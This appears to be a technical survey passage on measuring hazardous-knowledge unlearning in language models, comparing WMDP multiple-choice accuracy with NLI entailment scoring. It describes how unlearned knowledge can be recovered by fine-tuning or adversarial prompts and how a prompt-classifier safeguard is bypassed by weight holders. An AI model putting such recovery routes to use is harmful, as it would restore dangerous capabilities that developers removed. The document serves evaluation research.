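# Multiple-choice accuracy and entailment scoring as measures of hazardous-knowledge unlearning

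## What unlearning tests on hazardous knowledge are for

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps its other abilities. Interest in it began with privacy. Laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to demand the deletion of their data, but deleting a file doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. A later use is removing hazardous knowledge from large language models, which learn from published material on pathogens, toxic chemicals and software attacks in their training text. A developer may want to take out the dangerous part before releasing a model to the public.

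Researchers now use two scores to measure whether the removal worked. Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model ranks the correct option highest. The entailment score is the share of the model's written answers that entail the correct answer, according to a judge model. The two scores can give conflicting results for the same model. They come from different lines of research that differ on what a model should forget.

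### The forget set and the retain set

The usual ideal for unlearning involves a second model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, split the training data into a forget set, the texts whose knowledge should go, and a retain set, the texts whose knowledge should stay. A fresh model trained on the retain set alone would show what successful unlearning looks like: the changed model should behave like the fresh one, as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining a large model for every deletion costs too much, so researchers instead train the existing model a little further with a new objective. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give its general form:

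$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model moves away from the unwanted material. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises when the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of this loss. Nothing protects the model's other abilities if λ is zero, but the model hardly changes if λ is very large.

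As a harmless example, a developer might want a model to forget beekeeping. The forget set contains manuals and articles about hives, and the retain set contains ordinary encyclopaedia articles. A tester might ask what worker bees feed a larva throughout its growth so that it becomes a queen. The answer is royal jelly. The tester can give the model four options (pollen, royal jelly, propolis, beeswax) and see which it selects, or leave out the options and have it write its own answer.

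Even here, the data don't split neatly. Royal jelly also appears in children's books and on cosmetics labels, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out more generally in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that nobody can find everything in a huge training corpus that bears on one target. The forget set is therefore only a sample of the subject, and a method has to remove more than the sample contains.

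### WMDP and its proxies

The standard test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of 3,668 four-option questions. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe how a consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote it, with the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI among the institutions involved, at a cost of more than $200,000. Governments and AI companies already had tests for dangerous capabilities, but these were private and each covered a few narrow scenarios, so outside researchers had nothing to work against. WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (The first release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, had 4,157 questions, so the earliest published scores rest on a different set.)

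A public list of dangerous facts, with the answers marked, would itself be dangerous. Li and colleagues therefore collected questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it. For example, if the hazard were a technique for breeding queen bees by the thousand, a question might cover what a queen larva eats but not the technique. They started with threat models, which are accounts of the steps an attacker would have to take, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Experts also flagged sensitive material for exclusion, with two further reviewers for each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export rules.

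Using the public questions as a proxy assumes that a model without the nearby knowledge also lacks the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues checked this for biology by running Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on both the public questions and 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on the two sets was similar both before and after unlearning. This is decent support for the biology questions, but it comes from one model and one unlearning method, and there was no such check for cybersecurity or chemistry.

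Li and colleagues also draw a weaker conclusion from a high score than from a low one. A model with a high score may still be harmless, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. They write that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge that would help with malicious use. Most later work relies on this second inference, which holds for a model that never learned the subject but needs separate justification for a model that was trained to score low.

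### Three families of methods

Fan and colleagues sort twelve unlearning methods into three families by whether the forget loss acts on the model's predictions, its internal activations, or its reply.

Methods in the family that acts on predictions push the model's output on the forget set away from what the original model would have produced. The crudest is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards and makes the forget texts less and less probable. It has no floor, and Zhang and colleagues found that a model under gradient ascent soon loses its general abilities and writes gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), borrows from a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse half:

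$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model under training gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ is the same quantity in the original model. As "royal jelly" becomes less probable after a prompt about queen larvae, the ratio $r = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{orig}}$ and the loss both fall towards zero. Each training step equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by the weight $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes improbable. The weight shrinks more slowly when β is small. After a hundredfold drop in probability, it is about 0.02 for β = 1 but 0.77 for β = 0.1, so a small β leaves NPO close to gradient ascent, the method it was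 meant to moderate. Fan and colleagues tuned β between 0.01 and 0.1.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, leaves the output alone and works inside the network. At one chosen layer it drives the activations on forget texts towards a fixed random vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t\in x}\left\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

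$M_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, $L_x$ the number of tokens in the text, **u** a random direction and $c$ a number that sets how large the activations become. The later layers then receive activations they cannot process. A retain loss penalises any change from the original activations on harmless text. Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers behind the biology questions, plus passages on offensive security from GitHub, and used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They did not train on the questions themselves. RMU changes only three layers of the network, which affects what one can claim about the result.

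Rejection-based unlearning gives the model something definite to say. In its simplest version, known as IDK for "I don't know", researchers pair each question on the forget set with a randomly chosen refusal and train on the pairs in the ordinary way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\;y\in D_{\text{IDK}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

$D_{\text{IDK}}$ is the list of refusals; Yuan and colleagues used 100 of them. The method needs questions, whereas the other two families can work from plain text, so Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite their biology texts as questions and answers. A related method trains on pairs of answers in which the refusal is marked as better than the true answer. The IDK loss rewards the refusal and has no term for the fact about royal jelly, so the model may learn to refuse while still retaining the fact. Yuan and colleagues also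 found that models trained this way tend to become too ignorant, because the usual retain losses do not stop the refusals from spreading to questions the model should still answer.

### What "unlearned" can mean

Suppose the beekeeping model, after treatment, no longer answers "royal jelly". At least three different states of the model fit that observation.

Unlearning may erase the knowledge. The weights then no longer encode the fact, and restoring it would require teaching it to the model as if it were new.

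After unlearning, a model's weights may still hold a hazardous fact that ordinary questions no longer bring out. A specially constructed prompt or a little further training might still recover it.

The knowledge may instead be withheld, meaning the model can retrieve the fact but still replies "I don't know." If it is shown the four options, it may well pick royal jelly.

Legal and policy writing draws a coarser distinction. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removal, which targets the influence of training data on a model's parameters, from suppression, which targets the model's outputs, and warns against treating them as interchangeable. Unreachable and withheld knowledge both fall under suppression. Erasure is the hardest to establish. The survey *SoK* (2025) notes that true removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters, which scales badly, and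 that complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee even in principle.

The tests of RMU show how difficult it is to tell removed knowledge from withheld knowledge. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the right answers in the treated models' activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for adversarial prompts. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original Yi-34B, but produced nonsense after 2,500 steps on the treated version. This is evidence against withheld knowledge, although the search covered only one prompt from each of two subjects. Then they trained a treated model further on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. They concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The recovery is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, since the forget set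 would teach the subject even to a model that never knew it. Only comparing how quickly the treated model recovers with how quickly such a model learns could settle the matter.

Whether hazardous knowledge must be erased or only made unreachable depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can apply unlearning as the last step before release, and making the knowledge unreachable may be enough if users cannot get it out with any prompt. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so only erasure protects in that case. Getting a model to withhold the knowledge adds little in either case. Models already refuse harmful requests, and Li and colleagues turned to unlearning because attackers get around refusals.

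### Utility

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" gives no information about royal jelly or any other topic. Zhang and colleagues use this example to explain why every evaluation of unlearning must also measure utility, which is how well the model still does on tasks outside the forget set. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a model producing only gibberish would also get a near-perfect forgetting score.

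The choice of utility measure matters because one test can miss damage that another detects. Li and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across school and university subjects, and MT-Bench, which grades conversation. An older unlearning method called SCRUB lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 58.1% to 51.2%, a moderate loss, but its MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions but could barely hold a conversation. RMU kept both scores nearly intact (57.1% and 7.10), but the MMLU average didn't reveal large losses in subjects close to the hazardous knowledge being removed. Accuracy on virology questions dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing among four options would give, and accuracy on computer security questions dropped from 65% to 45%.

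### Why there are two kinds of score

WMDP tests a capability, so an unlearning method doesn't have to make the model forget any particular text. Li and colleagues wanted an automatic measure that other researchers could run repeatedly while improving their methods, and four-option questions were already a common way to test what language models know. The format needs no judge because software compares the scores the model gives to the letters A to D.

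People who want particular texts removed worry instead about what the model will write. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark modelled on privacy requests, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. No model can know them beforehand, so researchers first train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget some. They can also train a model on only the remaining authors, which lets them compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the material. Nobody has such a model for WMDP. However, Fan and colleagues found that TOFU's preliminary training itself harms a model's ability to follow instructions.

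*MUSE* (2024) applies the same approach to news and books. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) explains that the news articles come from the BBC and were published after the release of Llama-2, the model family under test. One part of MUSE checks whether the model can continue a passage word for word. Another uses questions that GPT-4 wrote from the articles, each with a short answer copied exactly from the text.

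Both benchmarks score written answers by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Overlap is a poor guide to truth, since a wrong answer such as "Worker bees feed the queen larva beeswax" can share nearly all its words with the right one. Yuan and colleagues, who worked with TOFU, complained that most earlier studies judged a model's writing by ROUGE alone, and added several measures, including the entailment score. This score uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

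The entailment score was developed on questions about invented authors, while WMDP remained a four-option multiple-choice test. Fan and colleagues observed that studies of capability removal had mostly used multiple choice, then applied entailment scoring to WMDP by having unlearned models write answers to its questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still measures forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP and utility by accuracy on MMLU.

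## Multiple-choice accuracy: how it is computed and where it misleads

Two researchers can test the same unlearned model on the same WMDP questions and publish different accuracies, because the term covers several calculations. All of them end in the same average:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i=y_i\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $y_i$ is the correct option for question $i$, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the option the tester records as the model's choice. The bracket equals 1 if the two options match and 0 if they don't. The calculations differ in how the tester determines $\hat{y}_i$.

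### The scoring rules

Most work on WMDP uses letter scoring, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, set out in detail. The tester shows the model a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a named subject, then the question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model processes this text once and gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score for how likely that token is to come next. Software compares the logits of the four letters and ignores all the others:

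$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{L\in\{A,B,C,D\}} z_L(x)$$

In this formula, $z_L(x)$ is the logit of letter $L$ after prompt $x$. The model generates no text, and the formula always selects one of the four letters, even if the model gives them all a tiny probability and would have continued with a line break or a string of symbols.

A variation draws the letter at random according to the model's probabilities. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports accuracy this way, "at temperature 1". A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 40% on every question, and each wrong letter 20%, scores 100% if the top letter counts but only about 40% if the tester draws at random.

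Full-text scoring usually hides the options from the model. The tester appends the text of each option to the question in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$s_k=\sum_{t=1}^{|o_k|}\log \pi_\theta\left(o_{k,t}\mid q,\,o_{k,<t}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_k$ is the text of option $k$, $|o_k|$ is its length in tokens, and $s_k$ is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to those tokens given $q$. The option with the highest $s_k$ counts as the model's choice. Every additional token lowers the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so many testers divide $s_k$ by $|o_k|$. TOFU's measure of answer probability includes the same adjustment. According to Liu and colleagues, the tester raises the probability of an answer to the power of one over its length.

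The remaining rule is to show the options, let the model write an answer, and read the letter off the text. Sometimes there is no letter. If the tester counts those cases as wrong, the accuracy is a product of two quantities:

$$\text{accuracy}=\text{share of questions answered}\times\text{accuracy on the answered questions}$$

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024) reports both overall accuracy and accuracy on answered questions. Zephyr-7B after RMU got 14.6% of the WMDP biology questions right overall but 39.1% of those it answered, so it answered only about 37% of them. With letter scoring, Liu and colleagues report 29.7% for Zephyr-7B after RMU. The scoring rule may not explain the whole gap, because Doshi and Cooper Stickland also removed the subject's name from the prompt after finding that including it made models more likely to refuse. A reader who saw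 14.6% in one paper and 29.7% in the other could easily conclude that someone had improved or weakened the method.

The rules can give different results for the same question, as with the beekeeping question about the queen larva's food. The options are A pollen, B royal jelly, C propolis and D beeswax. The values below are invented.

| Scoring rule | Options | What the tester reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
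| Letter scoring | shown | logits: A 2.8, B 3.1, C 1.0, D 0.7 | royal jelly: correct |
| Full text, summed | hidden | pollen −3.9; royal jelly −4.2 − 0.2 = −4.4 | pollen: wrong |
| Full text, per token | hidden | pollen −3.9; royal jelly −4.4 ÷ 2 = −2.2 | royal jelly: correct |
| Written answer | shown | "Worker bees feed the larva in its cell." | no letter: usually counted as wrong |

Propolis and beeswax rank lower in both full-text rows. "Pollen" is one token here and "royal jelly" is two. The second token is almost certain once the model has produced the first, but adding it still drops the correct answer, "royal jelly", below "pollen" in the summed version. In the last row, the model has written a true sentence that doesn't answer the question.

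### Chance, guessing and scores below 25%

A model that guesses at random among four options gets 25% right on average. Liu and colleagues treat this as the target, and count an accuracy close to 25% as successful unlearning. No single test will land exactly there, and the expected scatter depends on the number of questions:

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{1273}}\approx 0.012$$

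On the 1,273 biology questions, 95% of guessing models would score within about 2.4 percentage points of 25%. The margin is about 1.9 points for the 1,987 cybersecurity questions and 4.2 points for the 408 chemistry questions. Two guessing models can differ by three points on the biology set, so ranking methods by a point or two near 25% is meaningless.

By this standard, RMU does not reduce accuracy to chance. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scores 29.7% on biology, almost four standard errors above chance, and 28.1% on cybersecurity, about three above. A model that guessed on every question would almost never score that high. Liu and colleagues say that RMU "successfully unlearns" both subjects, which is fair if they mean the size of the drop, from 64.2% on biology and 43.1% on cybersecurity.

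Raw accuracy also makes it hard to judge how far a score has fallen, because its floor is 25% rather than zero. Exam boards have long used a correction for guessing. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy $a$ is then $k+(1-k)/4$, and solving for $k$ gives

$$k=\frac{4a-1}{3}$$

Correcting for guessing lowers Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.2% to 52.3% before RMU and from 29.7% to 6.3% after it. RMU therefore reduces the raw score by about half and the corrected score by almost nine tenths. The correction also increases the error from 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

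The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, but many models will have partial knowledge. A model that could rule out two options on every question and guessed between the other two would score 50%. Under the formula, that score corresponds to knowing a third of the answers, although the model knew none of them outright.

A model that scores well below 25% may still hold information about the correct answers. Suppose the beekeeping model chooses a letter on each of 1,273 questions and gets 5% right. Guessing would practically never produce this score, so the model must still contain something that separates the correct option from the wrong ones. A tester could exploit this by crossing out the model's choice and guessing among the other three options, which would be right 31.7% of the time. Training with gradient ascent or NPO can produce such a score by pushing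 answers the model used to know below the wrong ones.

This inference only works if the model chooses an answer. In tests by Doshi and Cooper Stickland, Llama-3-8B scored 3.0% on WMDP biology after LLMU, an unlearning method based on gradient ascent. The overall score was low because the model answered only about 5% of the questions, some 64 in all. It got 59.4% of those right, which is evidence of knowledge, but they may well be the questions it knew best, so 59.4% is weak evidence about the rest. Doshi and Cooper Stickland had also picked their training settings by looking for an accuracy under 20%. A model that guessed on every question would almost never score that low, so the criterion favours models that avoid the right answer or give no answer.

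Some researchers report one minus accuracy as the degree of unlearning. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) does this for news questions from MUSE. The measure makes sense there because the model writes its own answers, so a model without the knowledge would have an accuracy close to zero. On a four-option test, a model without the knowledge would get an unlearning score of about 75 out of 100 by guessing, and a model that has learned to avoid every correct answer would get 100.

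### The case for the metric

Multiple choice became the standard because it is fast to run and easy to grade. Letter scoring takes one pass through the model per question, or 3,668 passes for the whole of WMDP. A written answer of 100 tokens takes about 100 passes, one after another, and then someone has to grade it. Because letter scoring is so fast, Liu and colleagues could test their method on 100 models, from 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters.

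The result is also easy to repeat. The same weights and prompt produce the same logits, apart from small numerical differences between machines, and there is no judge model that could give a different verdict or be withdrawn. Researchers know in advance what accuracy to expect from guessing, without training a model that never saw the material. The model also doesn't have to write about pathogens or software attacks, so researchers don't accumulate hazardous text that they must read and protect.

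Because so many researchers use the same questions, new methods can be compared with earlier ones. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 72 papers on language-model unlearning from that year and found that TOFU and WMDP alone accounted for the evaluations in 31% of them. Such comparisons are reliable only to the extent that the scoring rules match. Open-ended tests have the same problem, and their scores can also differ because of the choice of judge.

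People generally find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it, and something similar seems to hold for unlearned models. Sondej and Yang tried a training objective that directly lowered the logit of the correct answer's tokens. The model could no longer produce the hazardous answers, but it still recognised them among the options, so a tester who looked only at what it wrote would have concluded that the facts were gone. Sondej and Yang consider recognition much less harmful than recall, but they took the result as a warning that the objective might fail in other ways too. They switched to an objective that acts on the model's internal activations, which removed both recall and recognition.

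### How a low score can overstate forgetting

Letter scoring depends only on which of the four letter logits is largest. If the logit for "royal jelly", the correct answer, falls from 8.0 to 3.0 while the logit for "pollen" stays at 3.1, the model goes from right to wrong, and it would get the same score if the correct letter had lost by a much wider margin. The tester sees the same wrong answer whether the fact is gone from the weights, is still there but no longer affects the letter logits, or is present but narrowly outweighed by a general preference for A. NPO can even collapse the letter logits altogether.

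Liu and colleagues' method lowers multiple-choice accuracy on hazardous topics without changing the model's weights. A separate classifier reads each prompt. If it flags the prompt as hazardous, software adds noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, and the model answers from the noisy version. The designers use 100 questions written by GPT-4 to search for a noise strength that brings the model's score close to a target, which for multiple choice can be the score expected from random guessing. With this method, Zephyr-7B's accuracy falls from 64.2% to 24.7% on WMDP biology and stays at 58.9% on MMLU.

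All the knowledge is still in the model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who holds the weights can bypass the classifier, and they aim only to make the model's outputs resemble those of one that never learned the material. The 24.7% may describe quite well what an ordinary user gets from a model served over the internet. It is not evidence of erasure, and the designers had tuned the system towards the number they reported.

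A plain instruction can also lower the score. As a comparison, Liu and colleagues told the models not to give correct answers to questions in the hazardous subjects. On biology, Yi-34B-Chat's accuracy dropped from 76.2% to 43.0%, while Zephyr-7B's dropped only from 64.2% to 63.2%. Neither model lost any knowledge. Yi-34B-Chat's score probably fell further because it follows instructions better.

Accuracy also depends on the order of the options. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues took questions whose right answer was A and moved that answer to D. For a model treated with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, the unlearning score (one minus accuracy) rose from 76.0 to 100. Accuracy therefore fell from 24% to zero without any change to the model. Liao and colleagues explain that the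 treated model produces nearly the same gibberish for every question and is strongly biased towards A. Its original 24% came from the questions that had A as the answer.

Reordering the options can distinguish that 24% from the score of a model that has forgotten the subject and guesses. A guessing model scores about 25% in any order, while the score of a model that always picks the same letter depends on how many correct answers are in that position. The 0% after reordering is also the second exception to the rule about scores below 25%, because it resulted from position alone and the model did not have to recognise any answers.

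Other figures in the same paper fit this explanation. Gradient ascent and GradDiff both score 24.04% on biology and 26.89% on MMLU, and three methods score 24.66% on cybersecurity. Independent guessing on well over a thousand questions would rarely produce scores that match to two decimal places, but models that all answer every question with the same letter would always get identical scores. A tester can check this quickly by counting how often each model chose each letter.

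Prompt format has a similar effect. Doshi and Cooper Stickland found that adding worked examples to the prompt, rewording it or translating it could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold.

Some of these weaknesses affect any test of language models, unlearned or not. Thaker and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 but argued that fragility matters more in unlearning, where a fragile result may mean that the information is still available. They also reported that unlearning can make a model more sensitive to changes in the question. The benchmarks of the time kept forget questions and retain questions strictly apart. When Thaker and colleagues changed questions to touch on both kinds of knowledge, even loosely, some methods failed badly, either revealing what they should have removed or losing what they should have kept. An example for the beekeeping model would be a question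 about face creams that also mentions royal jelly. Real users often ask mixed questions, and neither the WMDP score nor the MMLU score covers them.

One check on a disturbed ranking is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on top of the model. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, the probe receives the unlearned model's output logits for a question and learns to predict the correct letter:

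$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{L\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\left(\mathbf{w}_L\cdot\mathbf{z}(x)+b_L\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}(x)$ is the list of logits. The tester trains the weights $\mathbf{w}_L$ and offsets $b_L$ on half of the questions, then runs the probe on the other half. If unlearning had merely shifted every answer by one letter, so that the model chose C whenever it would have chosen B, its accuracy would be close to zero, but the probe would quickly learn to undo the shift. If no information about the right answer reaches the logits, the probe's accuracy should stay near 25%.

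A probe that finds the answers is strong evidence that the information is present, but a failed probe is weaker evidence that it is absent. Half of the biology questions provides only about 636 training examples, while the full vocabulary has tens of thousands of logits. A probe that uses all of them can easily overfit the training half and miss a real pattern. It also can't detect information that doesn't reach the output. For RMU, Li and colleagues applied their probe to the network's internal activations, which can reveal more of that information, though the probe still searches for only one simple kind of pattern.

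### How a high score can overstate what remains

The four options give the model information that a user asking an open question wouldn't supply. Some of this help is legitimate, since the format only requires the model to recognise the correct answer. But the wording of the options can also give the answer away. If the options for the queen-larva question were "honey", "water", "wax" and "a protein-rich secretion from the glands of young worker bees", someone who had never heard of royal jelly would probably choose the last one, because question writers tend to take more care over the correct answer than over the wrong ones.

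The standard way to detect this is a choices-only test, in which the model sees the four options without the question and has to choose one. If the options contained no clues, accuracy would be about 25%. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran the test with four language models on three common multiple-choice datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model beat a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer, by up to 33 percentage points. They found that memorised test questions could not fully explain the result, and that models can sometimes infer the question from the options. A fair number of WMDP's biology questions can also be answered from the options alone.

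Sondej and Yang found the problem while investigating why some unlearned answers came back. They had removed facts from Llama-3.1-8B, then trained it further on other facts from the same field to see whether accuracy on the removed ones would recover. Accuracy recovered on 21 WMDP cybersecurity questions but not on another 7. They gave Claude the questions, options, answers and a measure of how far each had recovered, and asked for patterns in the text. Claude suggested that the correct answers to the recovered questions were often the most detailed option. The researchers then compared lengths and found that the correct option was the longest of the four in 52% of the 21 recovered questions and 14% of the other 7.

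This is 11 of 21 questions against 1 of 7. If length had nothing to do with recovery, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about 9% of the time. The researchers also found the pattern in the same questions they used to measure it, which makes a coincidence more likely. They present it only as a suspicion, but it is plausible. Someone who always picked the longest option would get 12 of these 28 questions right, or 43%, without knowing any cybersecurity. Since the further training used different facts, it may have restored the model's general ability to spot a likely-looking answer rather than the removed fact.

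Guessable questions can account for all of a model's score above chance. The correction for guessing turned RMU's 29.7% on biology into 6.3% of answers known. The arithmetic is the same if the model has none of the tested knowledge, but 6.3% of the questions, about 80, can be answered without it. A developer can't tell which explanation is right from the multiple-choice score alone. One who assumed that the 29.7% reflected remaining knowledge might continue training to remove knowledge that was no longer there, and damage the model's other abilities.

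General knowledge has the same effect. The beekeeping model is supposed to keep its knowledge of ordinary biology, which is enough to rule out beeswax as food for a growing insect. Guessing among the three remaining options succeeds a third of the time. An unlearned model that scores exactly 25% on a subject closely related to others on which it still performs well might therefore have lost more than the developer intended.

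### Repair or replacement

Critics of multiple choice disagree about what to do instead. Thaker and colleagues concluded that existing benchmarks were limited measures of progress at best and misleading at worst. They wanted tests that more closely resemble real use, and algorithms with provable guarantees. They noted that the WMDP paper had warned against relying on its benchmark alone, and that several later papers had done so anyway. Liao and colleagues would stop comparing answer letters and have a language model grade the unlearned model's written output from 0 to 10. This removes the dependence on option order, but the result then depends on the grader and its criteria. One criterion rewards a refusal that offers a helpful alternative, which reflects politeness more than forgotten knowledge.

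Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argue for reforming multiple-choice tests in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*. They favour written answers for many purposes, but think that multiple choice remains useful and that its worst faults lie in the questions. They borrow remedies from teachers and exam boards, who have dealt with similar faults for decades: rules for writing good options, scoring that discourages guessing, and item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones.

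To correct for a model's preference for one letter, the tester can ask each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. A model that always picks A then scores exactly 25%, however the options were originally ordered. A stricter version gives credit only if the model finds the right answer in all four positions. Random guessing would earn credit on about one question in 256, and always picking the same letter would never earn it. Either version takes four times as much computation, but still much less than testing with written answers.

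The usual penalty for wrong answers subtracts a third of a point for each mistake, so that guessing gains nothing on average. Under letter scoring the model can't skip a question, so the penalty has the same effect as the correction for guessing. The penalty adds something only if the model writes its answer and may decline, and then the tester has to distinguish an honest "I don't know" from a trained refusal.

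To remove guessable questions, a tester can run the choices-only test and drop the questions the model gets right too often, but this makes the test smaller. Sondej and Yang started from a version of WMDP without duplicates or skill-based questions, kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters, and excluded "all of the above" and "none of the above". This left 189 biology questions, and 144 after they dropped those on which their model did worse than chance before unlearning. With 144 questions, the margin around 25% grows from 2.4 points to about 7. They made these cuts for other reasons, mainly to get short, clean answers, and the length pattern still appeared in the cybersecurity questions.

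Better questions and an even spread of correct answers across the option positions would make a multiple-choice score a more reliable measure of whether a model can recognise the right answer. But no change to the options can show what the model would write if a user asked what to feed a queen larva without supplying answers to choose from.

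## Entailment scoring: how it is computed and where it misleads

Entailment scoring evaluates an answer that the model writes itself. A text entails a statement if a reader would conclude from the text that the statement is most likely true. For example, "Nurse bees raise every queen larva on royal jelly" entails "Some bee larvae eat royal jelly". This standard is looser than logical proof because readers may draw on ordinary background knowledge.

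The premise is the text taken as given, and the hypothesis is the text tested against it. An NLI model takes both as input and assigns a probability to each of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. For example, "Queen larvae eat only pollen" contradicts the statement that they eat royal jelly, while "Queen larvae grow quickly" is neutral towards it.

### From a written answer to a score

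The tester gives the unlearned model a question and lets it write an answer. Most studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so it writes the same answer every time. TOFU's questions come without answer options. With WMDP, the tester must choose whether to show the four options, and only hiding them tests what the model can recall unaided.

The NLI model then receives the written answer as the premise and the reference answer as the hypothesis. Its most probable label becomes the verdict, and the entailment score is the share of answers with the verdict "entailment":

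$$\text{ES}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{\ell}\; p_\phi\left(\ell \mid \text{premise}=g_i,\ \text{hypothesis}=y_i\right)=\text{entailment}\right]$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, $y_i$ is the reference answer, and $p_\phi$ is the probability that the NLI model gives to label $\ell$. If the NLI model gives 48% to entailment, 45% to neutral and 7% to contradiction, the answer gets full credit. If the first two figures were swapped, it would get no credit. A developer wants a low score on the forget set.

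The usual classifier is deberta-v3-base-tasksource-nli, a small open model that Damien Sileo trained on tasksource, a large collection of language datasets. Most unlearning studies give it the two answers but not the question, which causes some of its errors.

### Why the direction matters

Suppose the reference is "Worker bees feed a queen larva royal jelly" and the model writes "Worker bees feed a queen larva royal jelly, which they secrete from glands in their heads". If the model's answer is the premise, the label is entailment, because the answer contains everything in the reference. If the reference is the premise, the label is neutral, because the reference doesn't mention glands. The labels swap if the model writes only "Worker bees feed the larva", because the reference implies that sentence but the sentence doesn't mention royal jelly. On a forget set, the model's answer therefore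 has to be the premise, since the tester wants to know whether the answer reveals the fact.

Yuan and colleagues used this direction on TOFU's forget set but swapped the texts on the retain set. To check whether the model had made anything up, they required the reference to imply everything in the answer. Their results show that this swapped score can rise as the model gets worse. They used NPO, with a retain loss that keeps predictions close to the original model's, to remove 1%, 5% and 10% of TOFU's fictional authors. Word overlap with the correct answers on the retained questions fell from 0.86 to 0.52 to 0.32, while the entailment score on the same questions rose from 0.31 to 0.44 to 0.72. This is probably because a damaged model writes text with very little content, and a text that claims almost nothing follows easily from any reference.

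For questions about real people, Yuan and colleagues used the model's answer as the premise on both sets. Their reference answers were as short as "Dario Argento is Italian", which would not entail a full reply about the film director. An entailment score on retained knowledge is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which text was the premise.

### From trivia questions to unlearning

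Entailment scoring comes from question-answering research on how to mark correct answers fairly. Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, objected to marking answers by whether they match the reference answer's exact words. Under that method, if the question is where *The Curse of Oak Island* is filmed and the reference answer is "Oak Island", the true answer "Nova Scotia, Canada" gets no credit.

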